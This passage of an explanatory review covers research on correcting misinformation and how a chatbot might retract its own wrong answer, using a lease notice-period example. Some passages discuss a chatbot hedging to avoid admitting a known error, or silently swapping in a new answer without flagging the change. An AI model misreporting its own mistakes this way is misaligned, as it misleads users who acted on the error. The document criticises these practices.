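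Participants seem to have been only slightly aware of the difficulty. On a 100-point scale, they were about two points less confident in their answers after a retraction than after a new draw.

If retractions work less well because they take extra reasoning, they should work better when they take less. The last draw is the easiest to retract, because people can go back to the belief they held just before it. To discard an older draw, they have to work out what they would have believed from a set of draws they never saw on its own. When the retraction concerned the last draw, people learned 35–40% less from it than from an equivalent new draw, compared with 50–55% less for retractions in general. They also answered faster and more consistently.

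The 2021 paper found only a slight advantage for the latest draw, and in the warehouse fire experiment Johnson and Seifert found no detectable benefit from correcting a claim on the next page. The warehouse study was small enough that it could have missed an improvement of this size. Its students may also have already used the gas cylinders to explain the fire, whereas people who see a yellow ball have nothing to explain.

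### What this suggests for a chatbot

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that direct evidence corrects beliefs better than a retraction does, and that corrections work better when they come quickly. For a chatbot, that would mean correcting an error before the user receives further answers on the same subject. The draws in the experiment came seconds apart, so it can't show whether an hour's delay matters if nothing else happens in between.

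Saying "I was wrong about the 30 days" removes the tenant's reason for believing 30 but gives them no reason to believe 60. Quoting the clause that requires 60 days gives them that reason, and they can use it without reasoning back through the earlier answer. The quotation is also much stronger evidence than a single ball draw, which justifies moving only from 50% to 60%. A legible clause in the tenant's own lease nearly settles the question, so a tenant who reads it should end up much closer to the truth than the participants did after a retraction.

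The experiment offers less support for combining the two. When a new draw followed a retraction, people learned less from the draw than they would have without the retraction. If that carries over to chatbots, users may learn a little less from the right clause when the chatbot admits its error first. But the 2021 paper reported that people responded more strongly to new draws after a retraction, so the experiment's result isn't a good reason to leave out the admission.

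The design also leaves out most of what makes real retractions difficult. The computer has no reputation to lose, and participants have no reason to want the truth ball to be yellow. Forgetting can't explain the main result, because every earlier draw stayed on the screen. In one variation the researchers showed only the current ball. People's answers became more erratic and less accurate, and they may have learned even less from retractions, although that difference wasn't statistically clear. A chatbot's first answer has often scrolled out of sight by the time the chatbot retracts it, which is a reason to repeat the original answer in the retraction.

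People who understand a retraction can still use the retracted claim because it is useful as an explanation, which a coloured ball is not. In *To be continued*, a preprint reporting six experiments with 1,446 people, participants often relied on misinformation they recognised as misleading, and said they did so because it was relevant or explained what had happened.

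## What makes a correction work better?

Corrections usually weaken a false belief without removing it. Researchers use meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, to estimate how much of the belief corrections remove and how much remains. They often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If a correction lowers belief by one standard deviation, the average person who read it believes the claim less strongly than about 84% of the people who didn't read it.

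Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 results from 6,878 people. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 results. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, used 32 studies with 6,527 people to measure how much influence misinformation still had after a correction. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, give a figure for science alone from their 2023 meta-analysis. The table shows all four on the same scale, with the results from the two Walter papers converted from correlations.

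| Meta-analysis | Drop in belief after a correction | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy | about 0.75 | not estimated |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | not estimated | about 0.1 |
| Chan and Albarracin (science only) | 0.39 | no separate figure |

The two estimates of what remains differ at least sevenfold, although they are based on similar numbers of people. The most likely reason is that the two teams included different experiments and compared the groups differently. The smaller estimate is only just statistically significant. It would be unwise to quote either as the share of a retracted claim that remains.

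How well a correction works depends a good deal on the kind of claim. In Walter and Murphy's data, corrections lowered belief in claims invented for an experiment by about 1.1 standard deviations, but belief in real-world claims by only about 0.3. They also worked less well on political claims than on health claims. The tenant first saw the 30-day figure in this conversation and has no political loyalty to it, so the figure is more like the invented claims, and a correction should work comparatively well.

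### The figure of zero

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the near-zero headline figure in Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis mixed two different things. Some writers have cited the meta-analysis as evidence that correcting false claims about science has little or no effect.

Suppose people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 10. People who never saw the claim rate it 2, those who saw it rate it 8, and those who saw it and then read a correction rate it 5. The correction lowered belief by 3 points but left it 3 points too high. Chan and Albarracín counted the remaining influence as a negative number and averaged it with the effect of the correction. In this example the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's influence.

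Chan and Albarracín reply that they meant zero to stand for as much persistence as correction. They also point out that most experiments measured only one of the two effects, so combining them let the meta-analysis use more data. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the number. Butler and colleagues are right that the number doesn't show that corrections are useless. The 0.39 in the table better answers the question most readers are asking.

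Published research may exaggerate both how well corrections work and how much influence an error keeps after it is corrected. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections failed. They also found signs that studies showing little remaining influence from the error are missing from the literature.

### Filling the gap

The best-supported advice is to replace the false claim with another explanation. In their 1994 experiments on the warehouse fire, Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied less on the paint and gas when the correction gave another cause for the fire. Appeals to coherence, which explain the events without the false claim, had one of the larger effects in Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, at about 1.3 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky also found coherent corrections more successful. Studies that offer an alternative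 may differ from other studies in many ways, which weakens these comparisons, but here the results match those of the experiments.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites advice that the alternative should explain as much as the original claim did and be about as complex. "60 days" meets both conditions.

A list of possibilities is a poor substitute for a specific alternative. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, ran two experiments with the warehouse story. In the second, they added a sentence listing the usual causes of industrial fires to offer readers other explanations. Between 50% and 81% of readers in the corrected groups still blamed the paint and gas at least once, even though they recalled the correction, compared with 23%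 to 28% in the first experiment, which had no list. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups in the second experiment had only about 20 people each and the list itself mentioned flammable substances. But a chatbot that wrote "I was wrong about the 30 days; notice periods are usually 30, 60 or 90 days" would make the same mistake, because 30 is still on the list.

### Detail

A correction can also explain why the claim is false. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who worked on *Debunking*, says that merely calling a claim false, or briefly explaining why, does very little. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also concludes that corrections work best when they give a detailed reason.

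The evidence on detailed corrections is mixed. Chan, Jones and colleagues found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger drops in belief but also, to their surprise, with more persistence of the misinformation. This may be because researchers write more detailed corrections for claims that are harder to correct, but a comparison across studies can't establish whether that is the reason.

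They also found something more worrying for chatbots: corrections were less effective, and more of the misinformation persisted, when people had come up with their own reasons to support the false claim. A tenant who has spent ten minutes asking the chatbot why a short notice period makes sense may have come up with such reasons.

In the lease example, the useful detail to add is the clause itself rather than a longer apology. Tone seems to matter little. The American Psychological Association cites evidence that corrections work equally well whether they are rude, affirming or neutral.

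### Explaining how the mistake happened

Chatbots often explain their errors, for example by saying "I misread the deposit clause as the notice clause." This explains to the tenant where the 30 came from but doesn't show that the lease requires 60. Such an explanation sounds helpful because a reader who doesn't know why someone made a false claim may wonder whether the correction is any more reliable.

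Connor Desai and Reimers tested the idea. In their first experiment, 365 Americans read about the warehouse fire as a series of posts from an invented news outlet. One group read no correction. The other three learned that the paint and gas had never been there. One of these three also read that the false report was an honest mistake, and another read that it was a lie. Participants then answered seven questions, such as how the fire could have been avoided.

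The correction worked, since people who read no correction cited the paint and gas about three times as often as people in any of the corrected groups. But the explanations had no detectable further effect. Readers who were told the error was an honest mistake cited the paint and gas 0.89 times as often as readers of the plain correction, with a plausible range of 0.56 to 1.32, so this explanation could have helped somewhat or done slight harm.

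The second experiment, with 158 people, added a story about a van crash that an early report blamed on a drunk driver. The explanations again made no clear difference, and in both stories the group that heard about an honest mistake cited the false claim slightly more than the group that read the plain correction. The story mattered much more. In the van story, people who read no correction blamed drink 11 to 19 times as often as people who read one. In the warehouse story, they cited the false claim only 2 to 3.5 times as often.

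These experiments are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and an older study by Bush and colleagues, which Connor Desai and Reimers describe, found a marginal one. The explanations also concerned mistakes by people in a story, not by the speaker making the correction. Still, there is no good evidence that a chatbot's description of its own misreading will stop the tenant from using the wrong number. The chatbot also has to reconstruct its reasons from the transcript, so its account of why it erred may be a guess. An explanation could still be worth including, for instance if it points to another answer that the same misreading made wrong.

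### Repetition

Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when people had met the misinformation several times beforehand.

It is less certain whether repeating a correction helps. In a master's thesis at Purdue University, *Will Spacing Retractions Modulate the Continued Influence Effect?*, Arreola gave readers a news story with no retraction, one retraction, or several placed either together or apart. In the first experiment, one retraction reduced reliance on the false claim, but two did no better than one. In the second, three did better than one. Spacing out the retractions made no difference in either experiment.

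Three retractions in a row would be tiresome in a chat, and one thesis is weak evidence for them. A chatbot can repeat the correction more naturally when the subject comes up again. If the tenant later asks when to book the movers, it can answer "1 July, because the notice period is 60 days, not 30".

### Delay

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when they came longer after the error. The ball-drawing experiments also showed this effect, but the warehouse experiment did not. The psychological case for correcting errors quickly is therefore mixed, though the practical case is stronger.

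The time after a correction matters more than most experiments can show, because most test people within an hour. For *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) asked 612 Americans to rate 16 true statements and 16 false ones, such as that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. About two-thirds then saw corrections of the false statements and confirmations of the true ones, each roughly 57 words long. Everyone rated the statements again straight afterwards and a month later.

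Belief in the false statements fell sharply and then gradually rose again. The researchers scored the rebound as (d − i)/(p − i), where p is a person's belief before the correction, i is their belief immediately after it, and d is their belief a month later. Someone who goes from 8 to 2 and then up to 5 scores 0.5, and someone who returns to 8 scores 1.

People seem to drift back mainly because they forget the correction, rather than because they stop accepting it. Over the month, the rate of forgetting quadrupled, while the rate at which people remembered that a statement was labelled false but believed it anyway stayed stable. Differences in memory accounted for 66% of the variation in how far people's beliefs drifted. Part of this link may run the other way, since someone who has come to believe a statement again may guess that it was labelled true. Varying the order of the questions made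 no difference, but that doesn't fully rule this out.

Newer evidence suggests that the effects of a correction may last less than a month. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks. Simple reminders made the effects last significantly longer.

People hear claims about vaccines or politics again from other sources, but nobody else is likely to tell the tenant that the lease says 30 days. The tenant also needs the right figure for only a few weeks. But someone who goes back to the same lease a year later, to leave the next flat or advise a flatmate, may well remember the wrong number, whereas a corrected date in a saved letter will still be there.

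### Who makes the correction

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the misinformation. That is encouraging for chatbots that retract their own claims, but the finding again comes from comparing different studies. One possible explanation is that people find an admission convincing because the speaker has something to lose by making it.

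Researchers usually divide credibility into expertise, or knowing the subject, and trustworthiness, or being willing to tell the truth. In an experiment by Guillory and Geraci (2013), readers read that a politician had taken a bribe and then read a denial. Only the trustworthiness of the person denying it made a difference. In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) suspected that the experiment's design partly explained the result, because the "experts" included the politician himself and his campaign manager.

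They therefore varied the two qualities separately. In their first experiment, 53 students read several news reports. Each contained an important claim, for example that a mining company had polluted a river and killed its fish, and in most of the reports somebody later denied the claim. Ten minutes after reading, the students answered questions, and the researchers scored from 0 to 10 how much they relied on the claim.

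| Who denied the claim | Low trustworthiness | High trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low expertise** | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| **High expertise** | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Without any denial, the score was 5.3. Denials from untrustworthy people had almost no effect, even when those people were experts, while denials from trustworthy people improved the score by about one point. Ecker and Antonio consider even this effect weak, perhaps because the denials gave no reasons. In comparable studies, a retraction roughly halved reliance on the claim.

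Their second experiment, with 68 students, did not replicate the result. Reliance was 4.9 with no retraction, 5.2 after a retraction from a trustworthy source and 5.9 after one from an untrustworthy source, so neither retraction reduced it. Students who never read the claim scored 3.1. This time the students rated the credibility of every message as they read it, which may have made them suspicious of everything. Even the 23 students who rated the trustworthy retraction as fully credible averaged 4.8.

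*Vaccination against misinformation* also reports no advantage for trustworthy sources over expert ones. By contrast, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* describes a preregistered experiment in which people believed a correction more when the person making it had greater expertise or greater integrity.

Vested interest may explain some of the disagreement. Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, gave 226 people a version of the warehouse story in which an investigator says there is no evidence of combustible materials. The investigator has either over 20 years' experience or less than one. For half the readers, he also owns a lot of the company's stock, which would lose value if the materials had been there.

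When Anderson had no stake, readers believed him more if he was an experienced investigator, and afterwards they believed the original claim less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. When he owned the stock, experience gave him no such advantage. A second study with 353 students produced a similar pattern, and a reputation for honesty raised the believability of the retraction more than experience did. Expertise had a clearer effect on people's stated beliefs than on their inferences. In the first study, the reduction in inferences based on the false claim was too small to distinguish from chance.

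A chatbot can do little with these findings. It can't become honest or experienced by saying it is, and it can write "I have now checked this carefully" above a wrong answer as easily as above a right one. It can give the tenant the clause, so that the tenant can check the correction. Coming from a machine may not make a correction less effective. The American Psychological Association cites a study in which corrections on social media worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user.

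### Do corrections backfire?

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some people believed a false claim more strongly after reading a correction that contradicted their political views. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review, describes how the finding spread through academic and popular writing. The proposed explanation, a plausible one, is that people think of arguments against an unwelcome fact, and rehearsing those arguments makes them surer of what they already believed.

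Later tests mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In the largest, Wood and Porter (2019) chose 52 political issues that sharply divided Americans, presented corrections on them to more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that backfired.

Another worry is that a correction usually repeats the false claim, which makes it more familiar, and familiar claims seem truer. The best-known evidence is a study by Skurnik and colleagues in which a "myths and facts" text about vaccines made attitudes to vaccination less favourable after half an hour. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, note that this study remains unpublished and that more recent research hasn't produced the effect consistently. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, in *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, tried and failed to reproduce a backfire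 effect from a 2017 study of vaccine myths.

Backfire is therefore rare, if it happens at all, and some reports of it were probably chance results. Odd results still occur, and Ecker and Antonio recorded a score of 5.9 after a retraction from an untrustworthy source, which was higher than with no retraction. But a correction is far more likely to achieve too little than to strengthen the error. A tenant who badly wants to leave on 1 June may argue with the chatbot about the 60 days, and that is no reason for it to withhold the correction.

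### The lease retraction, rewritten

A chatbot could start from the barest retraction, "I was wrong about the 30 days", and improve it like this:

"I was wrong when I told you earlier that your lease requires 30 days' notice. It requires 60. Clause 14 reads: 'The tenant must give at least 60 days' written notice.' Your leaving date should be 1 July, so the date in your letter needs to change."

The evidence for each choice varies in strength, and almost none of it comes from conversations with chatbots.

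| Choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Correct the error instead of letting it stand | **Strong.** Corrections reduce belief on average, though estimates of the size vary |
| Give the new figure, 60 | **Fairly strong.** Experiments and meta-analyses agree, but most concern the causes of events |
| Quote the clause | **Moderate.** Detail usually helps, but few studies isolate it |
| Correct at once | **Mixed** for belief, though speed has obvious practical value |
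| Mention the 60 days again when the move next comes up | **Moderate.** Reminders prolonged the effect of fact-checks in large experiments |
| Repeat the retraction within the reply | **Weak.** Three retractions beat one in a single thesis, and two didn't |
| Explain how the misreading happened | **No benefit found,** in two experiments that could have missed a small one |
| Stress the chatbot's expertise or care | **Weak.** Results on credibility conflict |
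| Hold back for fear of a backfire | **Strong evidence against.** Large tests found no such effect |

If the reply has to be short, the account of the misreading should go first, and the new figure and the clause should stay.

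## Should a retraction be explicit, hedged or silent?

The rewritten lease retraction begins "I was wrong". The chatbot could instead write that the 30 days "may not be accurate", or start using 60 without mentioning the change. Researchers comparing wordings like these have mostly found small differences, and almost none tested a speaker taking back its own claim. The choice therefore depends partly on their results and partly on what the tenant would learn from each wording.

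### What a hedge can do

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "I'm not sure", that weakens a statement. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that everyday categories have vague edges and that hedges can make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. It also cites Fraser's later account, in which speakers use hedges to show how committed they are to what they say.

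People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Someone might write "I think there may be a typo here" about an obvious typo to be polite, or "mistakes may have been made" about a mistake they have already confirmed to avoid admitting it. So when a chatbot writes "the notice period I gave you may not be accurate", it could be softening its tone, reporting real doubt about the 30 days, or avoiding admitting a known error. The tenant can't tell which from the wording, and the hedge tells them something about the lease only if it reports real doubt.

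Using one phrase for all three purposes also makes the honest hedges less useful. Suppose a chatbot rechecks 100 earlier answers, confirms that 50 were wrong and doubts the other 50, 25 of which turn out to be wrong. If it writes "may not be accurate" about all 100, 75 of them are false, and users learn only that each answer is probably wrong. If it writes "that was wrong" about the confirmed errors and hedges only the doubtful answers, users can act on the confirmed errors at once and know that a hedged answer has an even chance of being wrong and is worth checking.

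Politeness is a better reason to hedge when correcting somebody else, because hedging spares their feelings. When a chatbot retracts its own answer, the only feelings to spare are perhaps those of a user who has already acted on it. "I'm sorry, I got that wrong" is polite enough, and it casts no doubt on the correction.

### "Definitely not true" or "might not be true"

The most direct test of hedging is a social media study by Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*. The researchers showed 2,228 Americans up to 28 headlines formatted as social media posts, half of them false, and asked after each one whether they would share it. The first time a participant chose to share a false headline, as 1,589 did, the researchers asked them to imagine that another user had commented on their post.

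The direct comment called the article "definitely not true". The hedged comment began "I'm not sure about this article" and said it "might not be true". Both then cited Snopes, a fact-checking site. In half of the comments, this second sentence said only that Snopes called the headline false, and in the other half it said the headline came from a website that makes up stories on purpose.

People thought the hedged comment was more polite and less aggressive than the direct one, but there was no clear difference in how much the two comments changed their minds. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the story seemed as accurate as before and 5 meant that it seemed much less accurate, the average rating was 3.54. A little over a third said they would reply to the comment, again with no clear difference overall between the wordings.

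Participants also wrote the reply they would send, and 819 other people rated these replies. Replies to the hedged comment were slightly more accepting, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups argued back about equally. Martel and colleagues had expected hedging to help, and they warn that their estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of wording. They also tested only one hedge, which may have sounded more uncertain than most.

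This finding may not apply to chatbots. The participants imagined the comment and reported their own change of belief straight afterwards, and nobody measured what they did later. The comment also came from a stranger, whose "I'm not sure" means little because readers have no reason to think the stranger knows much about the story. The tenant would read the same words from the system that has the lease and gave the original answer, and so might take them as a fair report of what the lease shows.

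A more basic problem is that only the opening of the hedged comment was hedged. The next sentence reported a fact-checker's firm verdict, so everyone read that the story was false, however the comment began. The equivalent for the lease would be "I'm not sure about the 30 days I gave you. Clause 14 says 60." That is an odd reply, but the tenant would probably change the date. The experiment provides less evidence about a retraction that says only "it could be worth checking", which a chatbot is more likely to produce.

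### "Disputed" or "rated false"

Warning labels on social media posts are closer to that case, because the label is often the only correction people see. Facebook began marking some stories as "Disputed" in December 2016 and stopped about a year later. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2019) tested that label against a firmer one in an online experiment with 2,994 people. Most of them saw nine political headlines, six of which were false. Some of the false headlines were labeled either as disputed by the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact or as rated false by them.

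| Label on the false headline | People who thought it somewhat or very accurate |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| "Disputed" | 19% |
| "Rated false" | 16% |

The firmer label worked better than "Disputed" by three percentage points, a difference too large to put down to chance. Using "Disputed" instead of no label made a larger difference, of ten points. Clayton and colleagues had predicted that the firmer label would work better because "Disputed" could suggest that the platform doesn't fully stand behind the fact-check.

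The vaguer label can also fail to reduce belief in a false claim. After the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter put "disputed" labels on Donald Trump's false claims of election fraud. Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, showed four of these posts to 1,078 Americans, with or without the labels. Among the 290 Trump voters, the labels made no overall difference to how true the claims seemed. Almost all the Biden voters rejected the claims anyway, so the labels could change little. Trump voters who knew a lot about politics rated the claims as somewhat truer when they were labeled, but the researchers urge caution about that result because the group was small and they hadn't predicted it.

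They suggest that "disputed" may imply mixed evidence or legitimate disagreement. That is plausible, but they didn't test a "false" label, so the experiment can't show whether firmer wording would have worked better on people with such strong views. The labels were also easy to miss. Afterwards, 47 people who had seen posts with labels said there hadn't been any.

The three experiments suggest that firm wording has a small advantage when people have no other information, but no advantage has been detected when firm evidence immediately follows. The small advantage is enough reason to use firm wording for a confirmed error, since the main benefit of hedging in these studies was that it made the person giving the correction seem more polite.

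### Giving only the new answer

A silent replacement such as "With 60 days' notice, your leaving date would be 1 July" contains no hedge and does not repeat the wrong figure. Many guides to correcting misinformation used to recommend leaving out the false claim, for fear that repeating it would make it more familiar.

Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this advice in 2017. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?* describes how 60 undergraduates read pairs of news stories. In half of the pairs, the second story replaced something that the first had said, in one of three ways:

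- It gave only the new claim. For the lease, this would be "With 60 days' notice, your leaving date would be 1 July."
- It implied that something had changed without saying what, as in "On a second look, you need to give 60 days."
- It stated both the old claim and the new one, as in "You need to give 60 days, not the 30 I told you."

The old claim influenced the students' later reasoning most when the second story gave only the new claim, and least when it stated both. Flynn and Li, who summarised the experiment for public relations professionals, report that all three versions helped. According to *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*, the researchers' explanation is that repeating the old claim brings it to mind together with the new one, so the reader notices that they conflict and can revise what they believed.

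Wong and colleagues used a similar design in their eye-tracking study. Each student read 12 pairs of stories, six of them from the 2017 experiment. In one pair, the first story attributed a fire to arson. One version of the second story reported only that the authorities had concluded lightning was the cause. Another also mentioned the original report of arson and reported that the authorities had ruled it out.

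| | No correction | New cause only | Old cause named and ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the old cause, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recalled the new cause | n/a | 65% | 77% |
| Recalled that the cause had changed | n/a | 32% | 53% |

Most of the drop in reliance on the old cause, arson, came from giving the new one. Naming arson as well reduced reliance only slightly more, by an amount that just reached statistical significance, but had a much larger effect on whether people remembered that the explanation had changed. The version that named arson also said explicitly that it was wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the denial. A chatbot's explicit retraction would normally include both.

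Remembering that the answer changed from 30 to 60 days could matter a good deal to the tenant, because it gives them a reason to go back to the letter and to the flatmate. If they remember only "60 days", they have the right figure, but nothing prompts them to look for the places where they used the wrong one. Neither experiment tested this, because the students had nothing to put right.

Reading speed may also have mattered. Naming the old cause helped fast readers more than slow ones. Slow readers did somewhat better than others when they read only the new cause. Wong and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it fits how people use chatbots. A tenant who skims a reply can easily miss an unstated contradiction.

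A second eye-tracking study, *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, also reports a benefit from naming the old claim. Some worry about familiarity remains, and the 2017 researchers still advise against repeating a false claim without need, because someone who never believed it might pick it up from the correction. Ecker et al. (2020) found substantial evidence against this. People who first saw a false claim in a correction didn't hold stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen it. But in the warehouse fire experiments, readers who saw only the correction did later mention the paint and gas. Either way, the tenant already believes the 30-day figure, so the chatbot risks little by repeating it once.

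A silent replacement in a chat also leaves the error visible, whereas a newspaper that alters an online story without marking the change at least removes the old text. A tenant who scrolls back finds "30 days" above "60 days", both from the same source, with no statement of which is right.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Chatbots often display a permanent notice that their answers may be wrong. A company might hope that this warning makes individual retractions less necessary. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

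Their two experiments had 1,223 American participants, 603 of them in the first. Most of those 603 read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written the article at the researchers' request. One group then read the notice. A minute later, participants rated how far they agreed with seven statements about the theory.

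People who had read the article agreed with the theory more than people who had read an unrelated one. The notice made no detectable difference, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by nearly six to one. Spearing and colleagues conclude that vague, tentatively worded corrections probably have only token value.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article that included invented experts and statistics. One group then read a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and outlined the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced people's reliance on the article by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect that left some of the article's influence in place. The study doesn't compare the notice and the correction directly, because they were in different experiments with different articles. The correction also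 supplied counterarguments, which probably explain part of the effect. Still, the study is good evidence that a general warning can't be relied on to replace a specific correction.

In both experiments, some participants first read a stronger general warning, which explained that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make things up. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the article they then read. Only the group that read both the warning and the specific correction was statistically indistinguishable from people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

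Clayton and colleagues found a similar problem with a general warning about misleading news. On a four-point accuracy scale, it lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 and of true ones by 0.12. Labels attached to specific false headlines lowered ratings of those headlines by 0.24 or more, without measurably affecting ratings of true ones.

These results count against a reply a chatbot could easily give after a mistake: "I'm an AI and I can get things wrong, so please double-check anything I tell you." This doesn't tell the tenant that the notice period is wrong, so they may still send the letter. The general warning may also make them distrust a correct answer about the deposit.

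### How people respond when an AI system is unsure

A hedge about a particular answer could do better than a general notice if it appears on the right answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI system which pieces to place. The AI system can see the pieces but not the pattern. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces, so the AI system can easily pick the wrong one without either partner noticing.

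The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether the AI system had chosen the right piece. People who couldn't see the board and read only the system's original message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and were no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones. Another group read messages that also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt whenever the move was wrong. They accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

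Part of that large improvement came from the better descriptions. But the researchers had put the hedges on moves they already knew were wrong. When they instead placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people followed them without making better decisions. That uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying errors (about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so many of the hedges were on correct moves. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly targeted hedges can do more harm than good.

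They also describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept them, but did not improve people's accuracy. We would expect this if the hedges didn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

In some tasks, an AI system's certainty may only slightly affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. The gap also appeared in the group that got no explanation from the system, so some of it may be because cases that were hard for the system were also hard for people.

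Language models have often been poor at hedging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models favored decisiveness over expressing doubt and so rarely hedged. In one study from 2023, the models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. In another, from 2025, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when people most need to know how certain an answer is.

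These models are older, but the puzzle experiments, which included GPT-5.5, showed a related weakness. When the researchers asked the models separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, the models' estimates roughly matched how often they were right. But during the conversations, the models asked for clarification on no more than about 17% of instructions, so they could evidently estimate their uncertainty usefully but mostly didn't express it to the person who needed it.

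A chatbot that doubts its answer about a lease can reread the clause, unlike one guessing at puzzle pieces, and it should do so before wording a retraction. Rereading will often show whether the answer was wrong, and the chatbot then needs to hedge only what is still unclear.

### The lease error in three versions

In the original example, the clause is legible and requires 60 days. This establishes both that 30 days was wrong and that 60 is right, so the chatbot should state both plainly: "I told you 30 days. That was wrong. It requires 60."

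Now suppose that clause 14 does say 30 days, but a later page says that Schedule 2 increases the notice period, and the tenant didn't upload Schedule 2. The chatbot missed that page the first time. It now knows that 30 is wrong but doesn't know the right figure. It could write:

"I was wrong to say that your lease requires 30 days' notice. A later page increases the notice period to a figure in Schedule 2, which isn't in the file you uploaded. You need to give more than 30 days, but I can't tell how many. I suggest checking Schedule 2 before you send the letter, because 1 June is too early."

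This reply explicitly withdraws the old figure and hedges only the new one. A less careful chatbot, unsure of the new figure, might hedge the old one too and write "The notice period may not be 30 days". The tenant would then think that 1 June might still be fine, although the chatbot had enough information to rule it out.

Repeating the wrong figure is also riskiest in this case. Flynn and Li note that the concern about familiarity is greatest when the corrector can't offer an alternative, and here 30 is the only number of days in the reply. Saying "more than 30" and ruling out 1 June gives the tenant something definite to use instead. This partial answer is enough to stop the tenant from sending the letter, though no experiment has tested whether such an answer fills the gap as well as a full one.

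In the last version, the lease is a blurred scan, and on a second look the figure could be 30 or 80. The chatbot now has a real doubt, and "that was wrong" would claim too much. If the figure turned out to be 30, the chatbot would have withdrawn a true answer. It could write:

"I told you that your lease requires 30 days' notice, but I'm no longer sure. The scan is blurred, and the figure could be 30 or 80. Could you check the paper copy before you send the letter? If it's 80, the earliest you can leave is 21 July."

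This is a good hedged retraction because it names the earlier claim, gives the reason for the doubt and explains how to settle it. "It could be worth checking" does none of these things. Listing 30 as a possibility would be a mistake if the chatbot had ruled it out, but here 30 may be the right answer.

If the tenant then finds that the paper copy says 80, the chatbot no longer has a reason to hedge. Its next reply should say that the 30 days was wrong, even though it has already said that it might be.

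## What do newspapers and scientific journals require of a retraction, and does it work?

Newspapers and scientific journals have written rules for retracting their own errors. Researchers have also studied whether journal retractions work, mainly by counting how often scientists cite a paper after it has been retracted.

In newsrooms and journals, "retraction" usually means withdrawing a whole article. In the sense used for the lease, a newspaper that corrects its own story is also making a retraction, because it is withdrawing its own claim.

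### Newspaper corrections

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, requires its journalists to label every correction as a correction. Its guidelines, which appear in Granite State News Collaborative's *What happens when a mistake is made?*, rule out euphemisms such as "recasts", "fixes" and "minor edits". The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* quotes AP's policy on speed: "when we're wrong, we must say so as soon as possible". That line sets no specific deadline.

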